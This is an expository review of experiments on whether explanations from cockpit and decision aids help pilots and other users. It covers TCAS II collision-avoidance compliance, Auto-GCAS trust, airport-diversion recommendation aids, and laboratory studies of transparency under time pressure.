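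Suppose an aircraft is flying level, 20 seconds from its closest approach to another aircraft, and the command is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who responds after 5 seconds climbs about 335 feet before the closest approach. A pilot who takes another 5 seconds to read the reason for the command climbs only about 210 feet, because each second of delay loses 25 feet of climb.

When two aircraft have TCAS II, the systems coordinate their commands so that one pilot climbs and the other descends. If the pilot told to climb decides that descending looks safer, both may descend. An explanation based on one aircraft's view of the traffic could encourage pilots to rely on their own judgement even when following the command would be safer.

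By Horvitz and Barry's reasoning, explaining a command to a pilot who must follow it helps only if the explanation prevents hesitation or disobedience. Pilots do sometimes hesitate or disobey.

In questionnaires from the early 1990s, pilots reported intentionally not following 24.7% of TCAS II commands (cited in Pritchett and Hansman, 1997, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*). Some had good reasons, such as seeing the other aircraft or having heard its plans on the radio. The figure comes from the system's early years, so today's rate may differ.

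Pilots may check a command because they fear that the system has failed, think it lacks information they have, or trust their own judgement more. Experience may not reassure them, because real emergencies are too rare for them to see the system succeed often, and each unnecessary alert gives them a reason to trust it less. Pilots who obey a command may also have lost time checking it first, so counting only disobeyed commands understates how often pilots check.

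### Better traffic displays, worse compliance

Pritchett and Hansman's first experiment tested how pilots responded to commands to avoid a collision while landing alongside another aircraft. Eighteen airline pilots, averaging 15,200 flight hours, each flew 36 simulated approaches to one of two parallel runways 4,300 feet apart. They had no view outside. On every approach, the other aircraft strayed towards them. In the most deliberate version, it turned off its own path and would have come within 500 feet of the pilot's aircraft in 30 to 45 seconds if neither pilot had reacted.

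The pilots received commands from a modified version of TCAS II on two-thirds of the approaches. On the rest, they had only a traffic display and had to choose a manoeuvre themselves. The experiment did not include deliberately wrong commands, but TCAS II was not designed for aircraft flying this close together.

Pritchett and Hansman use "conformance" to mean obeying a command, whereas in the controller studies it means that an advisory resembles the controller's own solution. The commands changed what many pilots did, but far from all of them. By Pritchett and Hansman's measure, pilots failed to follow the command on about 40% of the approaches that had one. Without commands, their manoeuvres differed from what TCAS II would have advised about 75% of the time.

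Slow reactions were not the main reason pilots failed to follow the commands. About two-thirds of the responses came within 5 seconds, but only 61% of those matched the command. Many pilots turned, although the commands were only to climb or descend. After the alert, they turned away from the other aircraft on 34% of approaches, towards it on 11%, and first one way and then the other on 23%. Pilots who did not follow the command turned more often, perhaps because they thought a turn made the climb or descent unnecessary.

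The basic traffic display was a map seen from above, with the other aircraft's altitude shown as a number. One enhanced version added the other aircraft's approach path and a magnified view of nearby traffic. Another showed the traffic on the main flight display, as seen along the approach path. A third combined the two.

| Result | Effect of the enhanced displays |
|---|---|
| Pilots' preference | Strongly in favour, especially of both additions together |
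| Manoeuvres before any alert | Fewer with the enhanced map (p < .01) |
| Compliance with commands | Lower with the enhanced map (p < .01) and with traffic on the main flight display (p < .05) |
| Near misses | More frequent |

The enhanced displays, which showed whether the other aircraft was still on its own path, helped pilots make fewer manoeuvres before an alert. Pilots manoeuvred early on 17% of approaches overall, though they may have been unusually cautious because the other aircraft strayed every time.

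The same path marking probably contributed to the lower compliance. Seventeen of the 18 pilots liked it, and some said it freed them from watching how quickly the other aircraft was closing in. But TCAS II uses closing speed to estimate the time to a collision, so a pilot watching only the distance from the path could think there was plenty of time when TCAS II had already issued a command. The map also made horizontal movement much easier to see than vertical movement, which may have made a turn look like the natural response.

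Near misses were more common when pilots did not follow the command, perhaps partly because harder situations led to both. Pilots who received a command but did not follow it still kept at least 1,000 feet away more often than pilots who received no command, so the alert itself seems to have helped by prompting them to act.

The p-values are probably too low, because Pritchett and Hansman used unpaired tests that treated the approaches as independent observations, although each pilot flew many of them. The results are still a serious objection to judging a display by pilots' preferences, since pilots preferred the displays that left them worse at avoiding the other aircraft.

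### Showing the rule behind the alert

The enhanced displays showed more traffic, but not why TCAS II had issued the command. Pritchett and Hansman next looked for a display that would make pilots' judgement agree more closely with the alerts. They describe two follow-up experiments in a conference paper with the same title as their full report.

The first experiment had no alerts. Nineteen people, including two airline pilots and eleven students with no flying experience, watched another aircraft on a parallel approach and pressed a button when they thought it was straying towards them. On average, they reacted when it was 1,346 feet to the side, whether it was approaching quickly or slowly.

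This rule is easy to apply, but the time it leaves depends on how fast the sideways gap is closing. At 50 feet per second, a gap of 1,346 feet closes in about 27 seconds. At 200 feet per second, which the fastest intruders could reach, it closes in less than 7. In the scenarios with fast intruders, 42% of reactions came too late for any of the six available manoeuvres to work. Showing the other aircraft's heading or its projected path for the next 15 seconds made no detectable difference.

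Participants also chose to turn away 91% of the time, with or without a climb. A TCAS II command to descend straight ahead would therefore contradict the response most of them thought was obvious.

In the second experiment, the display could show the rule that triggered an alert. This was an explanation display in the full sense, because it showed why the alert had come when it did. The researchers used two rules:

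- The strip rule triggered an alert when either aircraft entered a fixed zone between the two approach paths. It resembled the way participants had judged the danger for themselves.
- The probability rule, developed at MIT, used the other aircraft's position, heading, speed and bank to estimate the risk of collision. It drew a boundary around the dangerous positions, and the shape of the boundary changed every second.

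The probability rule gives fewer false alarms because an aircraft that drifts into the strip but will pass safely ahead does not trigger it. It also gives fewer late alerts because an aircraft approaching quickly triggers it before reaching the strip. However, its boundary is harder to understand and could be distracting.

Twelve people took part, none of them airline pilots. The researchers combined each type of alert with each display, so the boundary on the screen sometimes matched the alert and sometimes contradicted it. Participants could use their own judgement instead of obeying the alert.

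Without alerts, people's reactions moved closer to whichever rule the display showed. With alerts from the probability rule, they responded fastest when they could also see that rule's boundary. Their reactions were furthest from the alert when the display showed the strip, but these differences were not significant.

The same pattern appeared in a larger experiment, which Pritchett describes in a research summary also called *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*. The 45 participants each completed 45 runs. When alerts came from the probability rule, participants' reactions matched the rule most closely if the display showed its boundary and least closely if it showed the strip. Participants also made earlier, safer decisions with the boundary. Pritchett notes that the boundary may simply have made them react sooner to everything, without helping them distinguish dangerous situations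 from safe ones.

When participants were free to use their judgement, they reacted about 5 seconds after an alert on average, which is the whole delay that TCAS II allows. Some of that was ordinary reaction time, but an average of 5 seconds leaves no margin for people who are slower than average or who have to start a real manoeuvre. Participants in this experiment only had to press a button while keeping the wings level.

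Pritchett and Hansman suggest two remedies for pilots who disobey correct commands. An airline or regulator can make the commands mandatory, but pilots then lose the ability to catch a mistake, and Pritchett and Hansman expect pilots who act without understanding the situation to react more slowly. Alternatively, designers can make the display agree with the reasoning behind the command, so that checking it is quick and usually ends in agreement. The second approach works only if pilots can take in the reasoning at a glance and the command is right, since a matching display could make a wrong command more convincing.

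These experiments took place in the 1990s, and pilots today are much more used to collision warnings, so the compliance rates measured then are a poor guide to current practice. But pilots probably still tend to judge by position instead of closing speed, because position is visible at once and speed takes longer to assess. The icing experiments are also more informative about people than about equipment. A modern aid may make different mistakes from the one Sarter and Schroeder used, but a command from it would still let the pilot skip the step in which they might notice a mistake.

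### Trust formed before the emergency

Fighter pilots flying low can have too little time even to follow a command. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, briefly takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot does not have to approve the manoeuvre, so the system is not a decision aid. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how it saved an F-16 trainee who had lost consciousness under high acceleration and so could not have used an explanation.

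Pilots' trust still matters, because a pilot who expects the system to interfere has a reason to switch it off or resist the recovery. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues have studied where this trust comes from. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) looked at the system's history, including the influence of military culture, organisation and the system's capabilities. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) then interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study, reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*.

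Test pilots came to trust the system partly through training on the ground and in planned tests, which let them assess it, see demonstrations and verify that it was reliable. This preparation can include explanations too long for a cockpit, such as how the system predicts the aircraft's path or why it waits until the last moment. Pilots can ask questions and see what happens at the limits, so that during a dive they need to remember only the conclusion.

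Pilots' experience in flight could then support or weaken that trust. Test pilots valued a system that did not intervene unnecessarily and that recovered the aircraft much as they would have done themselves. In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons contrasts Auto-GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to appear on computer screens, which annoyed people because it had "zero shared intent" with them. A pilot flying low on purpose still wants to avoid hitting the ground, but would soon lose patience if the system pulled up on every pass.

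The recovery resembles the pilot's own manoeuvre, which is similar to conformance in the controller studies. This resemblance also avoids the conflict that Pritchett and Hansman found, in which the pilot wanted to turn but was commanded to climb or descend. Designers can remove such a disagreement in advance by changing the manoeuvre, so the pilot loses no time to it in an emergency. This isn't always possible when preventing collisions between aircraft, because the pilots' preferred turns may not be coordinated.

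The Auto-GCAS research relies largely on interviews and surveys, so it is better evidence of what pilots say they value than of the effects of training or experience. Test pilots also have unusual opportunities to see a system fail safely, whereas an airline pilot may learn about an aid from a short course and never see its limits. Confidence built up before a flight reflects how a system performs on average. It can prepare a pilot to accept a sound system immediately, but if a sensor fails during the flight, the pilot needs current information to know that the system is no longer performing as usual.

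## Do explanations help pilots choose where to divert?

Explanations have changed how pilots check diversion advice, but experiments have not shown that explanations lead pilots to better airports. In a NASA study, pilots who saw an estimate of the risk at the recommended airport checked the advice less often. In a German study, most pilots who had recommendations with colour-coded reasons chose an unsuitable airport, while most who had only the raw information avoided it. Letting pilots study their options before an emergency may save time once it begins, though the evidence is weak.

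### What the crew has to weigh

A flight plan already names alternative airports for ordinary problems such as bad weather at the destination. After a technical failure or a medical emergency, those airports may be out of reach, and the crew has to find another. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, a 2025 paper by Niermann, Küls and colleagues about a German diversion aid, cites estimates that 0.2% to 0.3% of flights in American and European airspace land somewhere other than planned.

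Fuel limits how far the crew can go. The weather matters along the new route and at the airport when the aircraft arrives, which may be an hour later. The aircraft's condition determines which runways are suitable: with an engine out, pilots can't land in as strong a crosswind, and with failed flaps or thrust reversers, they need a longer runway. If a passenger is ill, the drive from the airport to a hospital counts as well as the flight time. The company may prefer an airport with maintenance staff or onward connections, and the pilots may prefer one they know.

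Many airlines teach pilots to make the decision in a fixed order called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, then decision, execution and check. The hyphen stands for a pause to reflect. The process can take up to 20 minutes, according to research that Niermann's group cites. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in that time, so if the crew holds its course, an airport that was 50 miles behind it will be 200 miles behind.

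Pilots consider where to divert before anything goes wrong. Pilots interviewed for *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* said they routinely look at the airports around them and ask whether they could land there. Some airlines require crews to have a backup plan at all times. One pilot recalled a diversion in which the crew didn't need to consult anything because they had already decided where to go.

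### A risk estimate and the reasons behind it

NASA developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP) for a possible future job in which someone on the ground would help several airliners flying with smaller crews. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulator experiment in which 12 airline pilots did this job. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure. The ACFP used a planning algorithm to estimate the risk of landing on each runway within 200 nautical miles, and recommended the best one.

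Each pilot used three versions of the aid, in two scenarios each. The simplest gave the airport, runway, type of approach and distance. The second added the chance of landing at the first attempt. For example, 55% meant there was a 45% chance of having to break off and try again, not of crashing. The third also explained the estimate in a few sentences about conditions on the route, the approach and the runway.

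For half the aircraft, the recommended airport offered an 80% to 100% chance of landing on the first attempt. For the other half, the chance was only 40% to 65%, but every alternative was worse. Some recommendations were therefore risky, but none were wrong, at least by the aid's own calculation, so every refusal was a false rejection and the experiment could not measure overreliance.

Sadler and colleagues recorded how often pilots looked at other airports before deciding:

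| | Recommendation only | With risk estimate | With estimate and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The estimate halved pilots' search for alternatives, but only when it was reassuring. The written reasons added almost nothing to this effect. Pilots with an estimate also looked up the weather reports or approach charts behind a recommendation less often, and the reasons made no clear difference to that either.

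For a pilot with six aircraft to land, this was a sensible way to save time, provided the estimates were right. If an outdated weather report had led the ACFP to give a bad airport a 90% chance, pilots who saw that figure would probably have looked at other airports half as often as pilots who saw no figure, so they would have had fewer chances to notice the mistake.

When the estimate was poor, pilots seemed to believe it but doubted that the aid had found the best airport. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that describing the merits of one option does not show whether it is better than the others. The written reasons described the recommended airport, but pilots had to ask for the same information about each alternative.

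Pilots followed between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the condition. The paper's abstract says that agreement rose with transparency, but the statistical test found no significant effect. With high-risk aircraft, six of the 12 pilots followed every recommendation when they saw only the estimate, and two did when they also saw the reasons, but nobody tested this difference. The reasons may have encouraged some pilots to look for something better, but the experiment had no independent measure of whether they found it. The paper also doesn't report how long the decisions took.

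Trust ratings were highest for the version with reasons and lowest for the bare recommendation. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) analysed these ratings in more detail and found that pilots trusted the bare recommendation less if they had already used a version that explained more. Part of the difference may therefore come from losing explanations they had got used to, which would not happen to a pilot who only ever had one version.

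Higher trust also did not mean that pilots understood the aid. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested improving the ACFP by having it make decisions in essentially the way it already did.

### A recommendation that left something out

The 2024 experiment in *Beyond Recommendations* included a misleading recommendation. Zhang and colleagues recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew alone in a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320, with a diversion aid on a tablet beside the screen. The aid scored airports using a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not a learned model, but the formula combined so many criteria that its rankings were hard to trace.

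All the pilots had a table of nearby airports showing runway, weather, flight time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots had only this table, which appeared once the emergency began. A second group also received up to three recommendations, with yellow and red highlights on any criterion an airport barely met or failed. A third group could use the table and highlights throughout the flight but never received a recommendation. The last group had the same support as the third, plus recommendations once the emergency began.

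Every pilot flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the aid recommended. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The aid recommended Casablanca, and 31 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight who received no advice. The researchers had expected pilots to resist this option, because four pilots in a planning discussion had preferred to stay in Europe, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Because nearly all the pilots chose the same airport in each scenario, neither scenario could show whether the aid improved decisions or made them worse.

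In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before the aircraft was due to land there. The aid recommended Hanover, which is close and has good ground connections. But the aid did not account for traffic. Other flights to Hamburg would also need to divert, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The researchers told any pilot who asked about traffic that Hanover was running out of space, so those who still chose it had not considered traffic.

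| Version | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations and highlights | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots with only the table (p = .02, one-sided test for an increase). The other two groups did not differ significantly from the table-only group. With eight pilots in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from just below 1 to 39.

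The difference is smaller in the last column. Two of the pilots with only the table avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer, and never mentioned traffic. Among pilots who identified the traffic problem, the comparison is five against two instead of seven against two.

No group had recommendations without highlights, so the experiment cannot show whether the highlights increased or reduced overreliance. The highlights do seem to have caused some harm, however. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, which the aid marked in red. Pilots without highlights dismissed the wetness in a few words or did not mention it. Many pilots with highlights agreed that it was harmless but found the red hard to ignore. Four pilots with continuous support chose Hanover although it had not been recommended, and red marks on the alternatives probably contributed.

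The red marks correctly showed that Berlin failed the criterion, but that criterion hardly mattered. Traffic did matter, and the display had no column for it. A pilot could therefore check every highlighted value against the airport's own data, find no error, and still divert to an airport with no room.

Before the experiment, the researchers told pilots that the aid ignored anything outside the table and encouraged them to consider other factors. Six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations still overlooked the traffic, even though the closure was not urgent and they had enough time. But they had just seen the aid give two good recommendations in a row.

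### Reading the reasons before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues designed continuous support around the preparation pilots already do. In normal flight, the aid highlights problems that would matter in almost any diversion. When an emergency occurs, the pilot selects its type, and the aid adjusts the highlights and puts a black border around the new ones. For example, a 16-knot crosswind might be highlighted only after an engine fails. A pilot who has been following the table then only has to read the changes.

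The best test of this idea compares the group that had recommendations alone with the group that had both, because the groups differed only in what they could see before the emergency. In the most urgent scenario, a heart attack, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots with recommendations alone. The confidence interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster (p = .073), so this result is suggestive at best. The difference was 34 seconds and not significant after the engine failure, and there was no clear difference after the airport closure.

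Pilots' comments as they worked support the proposed explanation. During the flight from Tenerife, many pilots with continuous support had already picked Casablanca in case they had to land quickly. When the aid recommended it, they took this as confirmation. Pilots who received only recommendations more often started with the recommended airport and looked for objections to it, which took longer.

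However, the time saving appeared in a scenario where nearly everyone chose the same airport anyway, and the misleading recommendation came in the scenario where preparation was least useful. Pilots had prepared for an urgent landing, but when Hamburg closed they needed an airport convenient for Hamburg. Three of eight chose Hanover with both kinds of support, compared with six of eight with recommendations alone. This difference could easily be chance (p is about .16 on the same one-sided test). The experiment gives some reason to think that early support saves time in an emergency, but not that it helps pilots reject bad advice when time is short.

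Early reading was also of limited use after the engine failure. Pilots spent several minutes securing the engine before they turned to the diversion, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reassess the airports. Early reading helps most if the plan still works after the emergency begins and the pilot is free to use it.

Using the table during normal flight also takes attention, which the decision times don't include because the clock started only when pilots opened the aid or switched it to emergency mode. If one flight in 400 diverts and a pilot spends an extra minute per flight on the table, that adds up to 400 minutes of attention per diversion to save perhaps 82 seconds. This can still be worthwhile, since a minute usually matters far less in cruise than in an emergency. But the case is much stronger if the table replaces checks that pilots already make with several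 separate tools.

The pilots' comments suggest that the table alone would help. Thirty of the 32 said the main benefit was having the information in one place, which even the table without highlights provided. But after the engine failure, pilots decided 85 to 119 seconds faster with each of the three versions of the aid than with the table alone (p = .066 for recommendations alone, below .05 for the other two), so the highlights or recommendations did save further time when pilots had several airports to compare.

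Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or saw no benefit. All the pilots accepted the highlights, even though these appeared to influence the choice of Hanover, and many considered them less patronising than recommendations. Pilots' requests for explanation were mostly about the data. Seventeen asked what a figure included, such as whether the remaining fuel counted the final reserve, and only three asked why the aid had recommended a particular airport.

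### Usability and trust in the German aids

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has mainly studied whether pilots find diversion aids usable and trustworthy. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, tested an aid that monitors a flight and reports developments such as strong winds or a runway closure. Eighteen Airbus pilots each flew two simulated flights, nine with extra explanation pages and nine without. The pages gave the source of each message, the aid's confidence in it and the factors behind an airport's rating. Ternus wrote the messages by hand with help from experts, rather than having a working AI produce them.

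The pilots were not under much time pressure. On one flight, they were warned that both runways at Munich would probably close when they were 695 nautical miles away, or about an hour and a half at cruising speed. On the other, they were warned that the crosswind exceeded the company's limit when they were 225 miles away, or about half an hour.

| Result | With explanation pages | Without |
|---|---|---|
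| Usability, first and second flight (0–100) | 75.3, 77.2 | 73.3, 76.1 |
| General trust, first and second flight (1–5) | 3.67, 3.78 | 3.67, 3.78 |
| "Enough information to trust adequately", second flight (1–5) | 3.78 | 2.67 |
| Correct and incorrect decisions | Not compared | Not compared |

Pilots could work with either version, and both scored above the usual average of 68 for usability. The versions differed significantly on only one trust question, which was about having enough information, and only on the second flight. With so many questions, one such result could be due to chance. It does match the interviews, in which pilots in both groups wanted to know where information came from. However, several pilots who had the explanation pages forgot that they could open them.

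The NASA pilots reported more trust when given more explanation, but Ternus's pilots did not. One likely reason is that each of her pilots used only one version and had nothing to compare it with. Her experiment was also small. With nine pilots in each group, a difference had to be very large, about 1.4 standard deviations, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Ternus recorded what pilots said they would do. After the crosswind warning, for example, most began to prepare for a possible diversion and three decided to divert immediately. But she did not compare these decisions between the groups or include any deliberately wrong messages. The usability score of 77 is therefore not evidence that the explanations would help a pilot choose an airport.

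Niermann and colleagues describe an assistant, EIAAA, that is also intended for emergencies. It weighs 16 categories of information and recommends three airports. The crew selects one of four modes (general awareness, medical emergency, technical failure or landing as soon as possible), and each mode changes the weights. Medical mode, for instance, gives more weight to flight time and access to a hospital.

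Its explanations compare airports. In one view, information that is the same for all three airports turns grey and moves to the bottom of the table, so pilots need to read only the differences. Pilots can also replace the third airport with one of their own and see why it ranks lower. Comparing airports suits the decision better than a paragraph about the recommended one, and it addresses the question NASA's pilots seemed to have about whether there was a better option.

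EIAAA also favours airports ahead of the aircraft, which is practical because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decides. But pilots were more willing to accept airports within about 30 degrees of their current direction, and Niermann's group acknowledges that people tend to overlook good options behind them. An aid that shares this preference will seem more trustworthy to pilots but will be less likely to correct them.

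Eighteen airline pilots evaluated the design in workshops. The paper claims that the assistant significantly reduces cognitive load, but it gives no measurements of load, decision time or the airports pilots chose. The assistant's comparison view is promising but still needs to be tested with a misleading recommendation.

### Should pilots have to judge an aid during an emergency?

Pilots interviewed about diversion aids refused to calibrate their trust in the aids during an emergency. *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) therefore suggests supporting pilots throughout the decision rather than focusing on trust at the end.

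*Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, an earlier paper on the same two prototypes, gives some of the pilots' reasons, though from only three pilots. One said that worrying about missing or miscalculated information "occupies me more than taking the decision myself". Another reason was lack of practice, as one pilot had experienced four or five diversions in twelve years, too few to learn when an aid tends to fail. The interviewers also asked what pilots would do if the top-rated airport lay in a no-fly zone that the aid did not take into account. One replied that a system with so much influence on their decisions had to recognise such things.

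The point about effort is strong, because a crew that has to verify every value for three airports might as well fill in the table by hand. But a guarantee can cover only the conditions for which the designers built and tested the aid. In the Hamburg scenario, the aid worked as designed, so certifying its calculations would not have revealed that it ignored the other diverting flights. Emergencies are also likely to bring unusual conditions, such as a sudden airspace closure or a fault that increases fuel consumption.

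Pilots therefore have the strongest reason to check whether the situation involves something important that the aid leaves out. Suppose that asking air traffic control about traffic at Hanover takes 30 seconds, and that being turned away on arrival would delay the flight by 30 minutes. If only time matters, asking is worthwhile when the chance of finding Hanover full is more than 1 in 60. That chance is surely much higher after a large airport nearby has closed. A crew with a dying passenger has less need to ask, because it can declare an emergency and receive priority.

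A few words beside the recommendation, such as "arriving traffic not checked", could prompt pilots to consider what the system left out. The general warning that pilots received before the Hamburg scenario was not enough, but a specific reminder at the right moment might be. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only for omissions that the designers had thought of.

Pilots could learn other limits in advance. Niermann and colleagues want crews to compare EIAAA's suggestions with their own on ordinary flights, when they have time to find out why the two differ. That would give pilots the practice they lack, but they would not see how the aid handles a closed airport and dozens of diverting aircraft. The developers are also testing a mode that lets pilots simulate technical failures and watch the recommendations change. Exercises would be most useful for calibrating trust if they included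 cases that the aid gets wrong.

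## What happens to the benefit when the time limit is shortened?

In the most direct test, an explanation still helped people who had less than half the usual time to decide, but it did not make up for the lost time. Related experiments suggest that explanations help mostly by getting people to accept more correct advice, and very little by getting them to reject more wrong advice.

Few aviation experiments vary the time limit itself. In most of the pilot and controller studies described so far, everyone worked at the same pace. In others, both the urgency and the problem changed. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had pilots handle a heart attack in one scenario and a closed airport in another. Linköping University's *Explain yourself*, a project on explaining automation to its users, notes a general shortage of findings on transparency and says that explanations are hardest to design for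 safety-critical work, where time is often limited. The closest tests therefore come from laboratory tasks, mostly with students or online workers.

### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia use a task based on military work. The participant chooses which of two uninhabited air, land or water vehicles to send to search an area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and lower is better. The weight of each score varies by mission. If travel time counts for 80%, the participant can almost ignore the other two scores, but if two scores count for 45% each, both need attention. Symbols on a map show conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's score only if they are on its path.

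A simulated decision aid, the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts it or chooses the other vehicle, Plan B. The researchers decide in advance which recommendations are wrong.

With low transparency, the display shows how much importance the aid gave each score. With high transparency, it also shows which vehicle the aid considered better on each score and a bar graph of how it calculated the scores. The graph includes the conditions the aid counted and how much it added or subtracted for each.

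Suppose travel time matters most, and the scores are 12 for the aerial vehicle and 15 for the ground vehicle. Rain on the aerial vehicle's path should add 5 to its score, but the aid misses the rain and recommends the aerial vehicle. With low transparency, the participant has to find the rain on the map, work out that 12 becomes 17, and compare that with 15. With high transparency, the graph shows a bar of 12 with no rain symbol above it, so the participant only has to notice that the rain symbol on the map is missing from the graph. But a participant who looks only at the graph will see an explanation that appears to support the wrong vehicle.

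### 25 seconds or 12

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide whether to accept an automated aid's advice. With 12 seconds, they were less accurate in both accepting and rejecting the advice and rated their workload higher. High transparency made them more accurate and raised their ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit.

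An explanation can help at both time limits without protecting people from the shorter one. Invented accuracy figures show the difference:

| | 25 seconds | 12 seconds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| High transparency, if it only helps | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| High transparency, if it also removes the harm | 85% | 85% | None |

Tatasciore and Loft's result resembles the middle row. A designer could reasonably show such an explanation to someone with 12 seconds to decide, but could not use it to justify allowing only 12 seconds. In the invented example, people with the explanation and 12 seconds still do worse than people with 25 seconds and no explanation. High transparency may have reduced the harm slightly, since a null result does not rule out a small effect.

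*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024) reports that, in the time-limit experiment, high transparency improved accuracy mostly by increasing correct acceptances, with less effect on correct rejections. High transparency also made participants more inclined to agree with the aid, but it did not change their workload ratings. The experiment could not show whether transparency made decisions faster, because the researchers had set the decision time.

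In a later experiment on the same task, participants with low transparency and a 25-second limit took 11 to 12 seconds on average to decide correctly. A 12-second limit would therefore be barely enough for an average mission and too short for a hard one.

### Adding the aid's confidence

In that later experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students each complete 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high. The aid was wrong on 25% of missions. In one in ten of its right recommendations, it also made a harmless mistake in its calculation, so participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted an error. About half the students also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The results for the 64 who did not see its confidence were:

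| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |

In 100 missions, students with high transparency would accept about 68 of the 75 right recommendations instead of 64, and would reject 18 of the 25 wrong ones either way. The higher d′ shows that high transparency made students better at telling right advice from wrong, but it also made them more likely to agree. Both changes increased acceptance of right advice, but they offset each other when the advice was wrong.

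In the expected-value model, the increase in correct rejections, h, would be about zero here. The display was still worth having because it reduced false rejections, which the model treats as constant, and saved about a second per decision. But one second is small compared with the cut in the time limit from 25 seconds to 12, which may partly explain why transparency did not offset the shorter limit.

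The pattern is fairly consistent in this task. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of the group's experiments and found more correct acceptances, faster correct decisions, lower workload and a stronger tendency to agree with the aid, but no clear change in correct rejections. They left the time-limit experiment out of the comparison of decision times. Other designs may do better on correct rejections. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an earlier study in which more transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections.

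The confidence labels added nothing overall. The aid described itself as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the students had learned that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate. Students did use them, as Tatasciore and colleagues report:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
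| Time to a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Students were more suspicious of advice labelled as less confident and took longer over it, but they were no better at telling whether it was right. The benefit of high transparency was about the same with either label, so the lower label did not help students use the graph in the detailed explanation to spot mistakes.

This seems to conflict with the icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence stalled less often. One reason may be that low confidence was a stronger warning in the icing experiment, where the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some said that they did. In the vehicle task, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often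 than not, so the same strategy would have made students less accurate. A confidence indication is much more useful when it identifies advice that is probably wrong, not just less reliable.

Another reason, Tatasciore and colleagues suggest, is that their students had only one task. Confidence labels may help more when another task leaves little time to check the advice. If so, the experiment would underestimate the labels' value to a pilot who is also flying the aircraft.

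### Checking when more is at stake

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied the stakes instead of the time limit. Their participants also assigned vehicles to missions, and the payment system made some decisions riskier than others. They could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money.

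When the risk was high, participants checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. More transparency did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload. But participants given more transparency checked less often and, unlike the others, did not spend extra time on high-risk decisions.

An explanation display could reduce checking, and so save time, in two ways. It may already show what a check would reveal. A participant who can see that the aid included the rain, and added the right amount for it, has little reason to repeat the sum on a calculator. Or the display may only make the advice look well founded, so that people stop checking without having learned whether it is right.

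Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and each check takes 5 seconds and always reveals a mistake. People choose recommendations to check at random, checking 60 without the display and 40 with it. The display saves them 100 seconds, but they check two fewer wrong recommendations on average. It therefore has to reveal at least two mistakes without a check to avoid increasing overreliance.

Accuracy did not change, which suggests that participants in this experiment lost little by checking less. But this result applies only to the kinds of mistakes the experiment included. If an aid leaves something out of both its calculation and its explanation, as the diversion aid did with traffic at Hanover, an independent check may be the only way to find the mistake. A crew with time to spare also may not benefit from losing the extra time that people spend on risky decisions.

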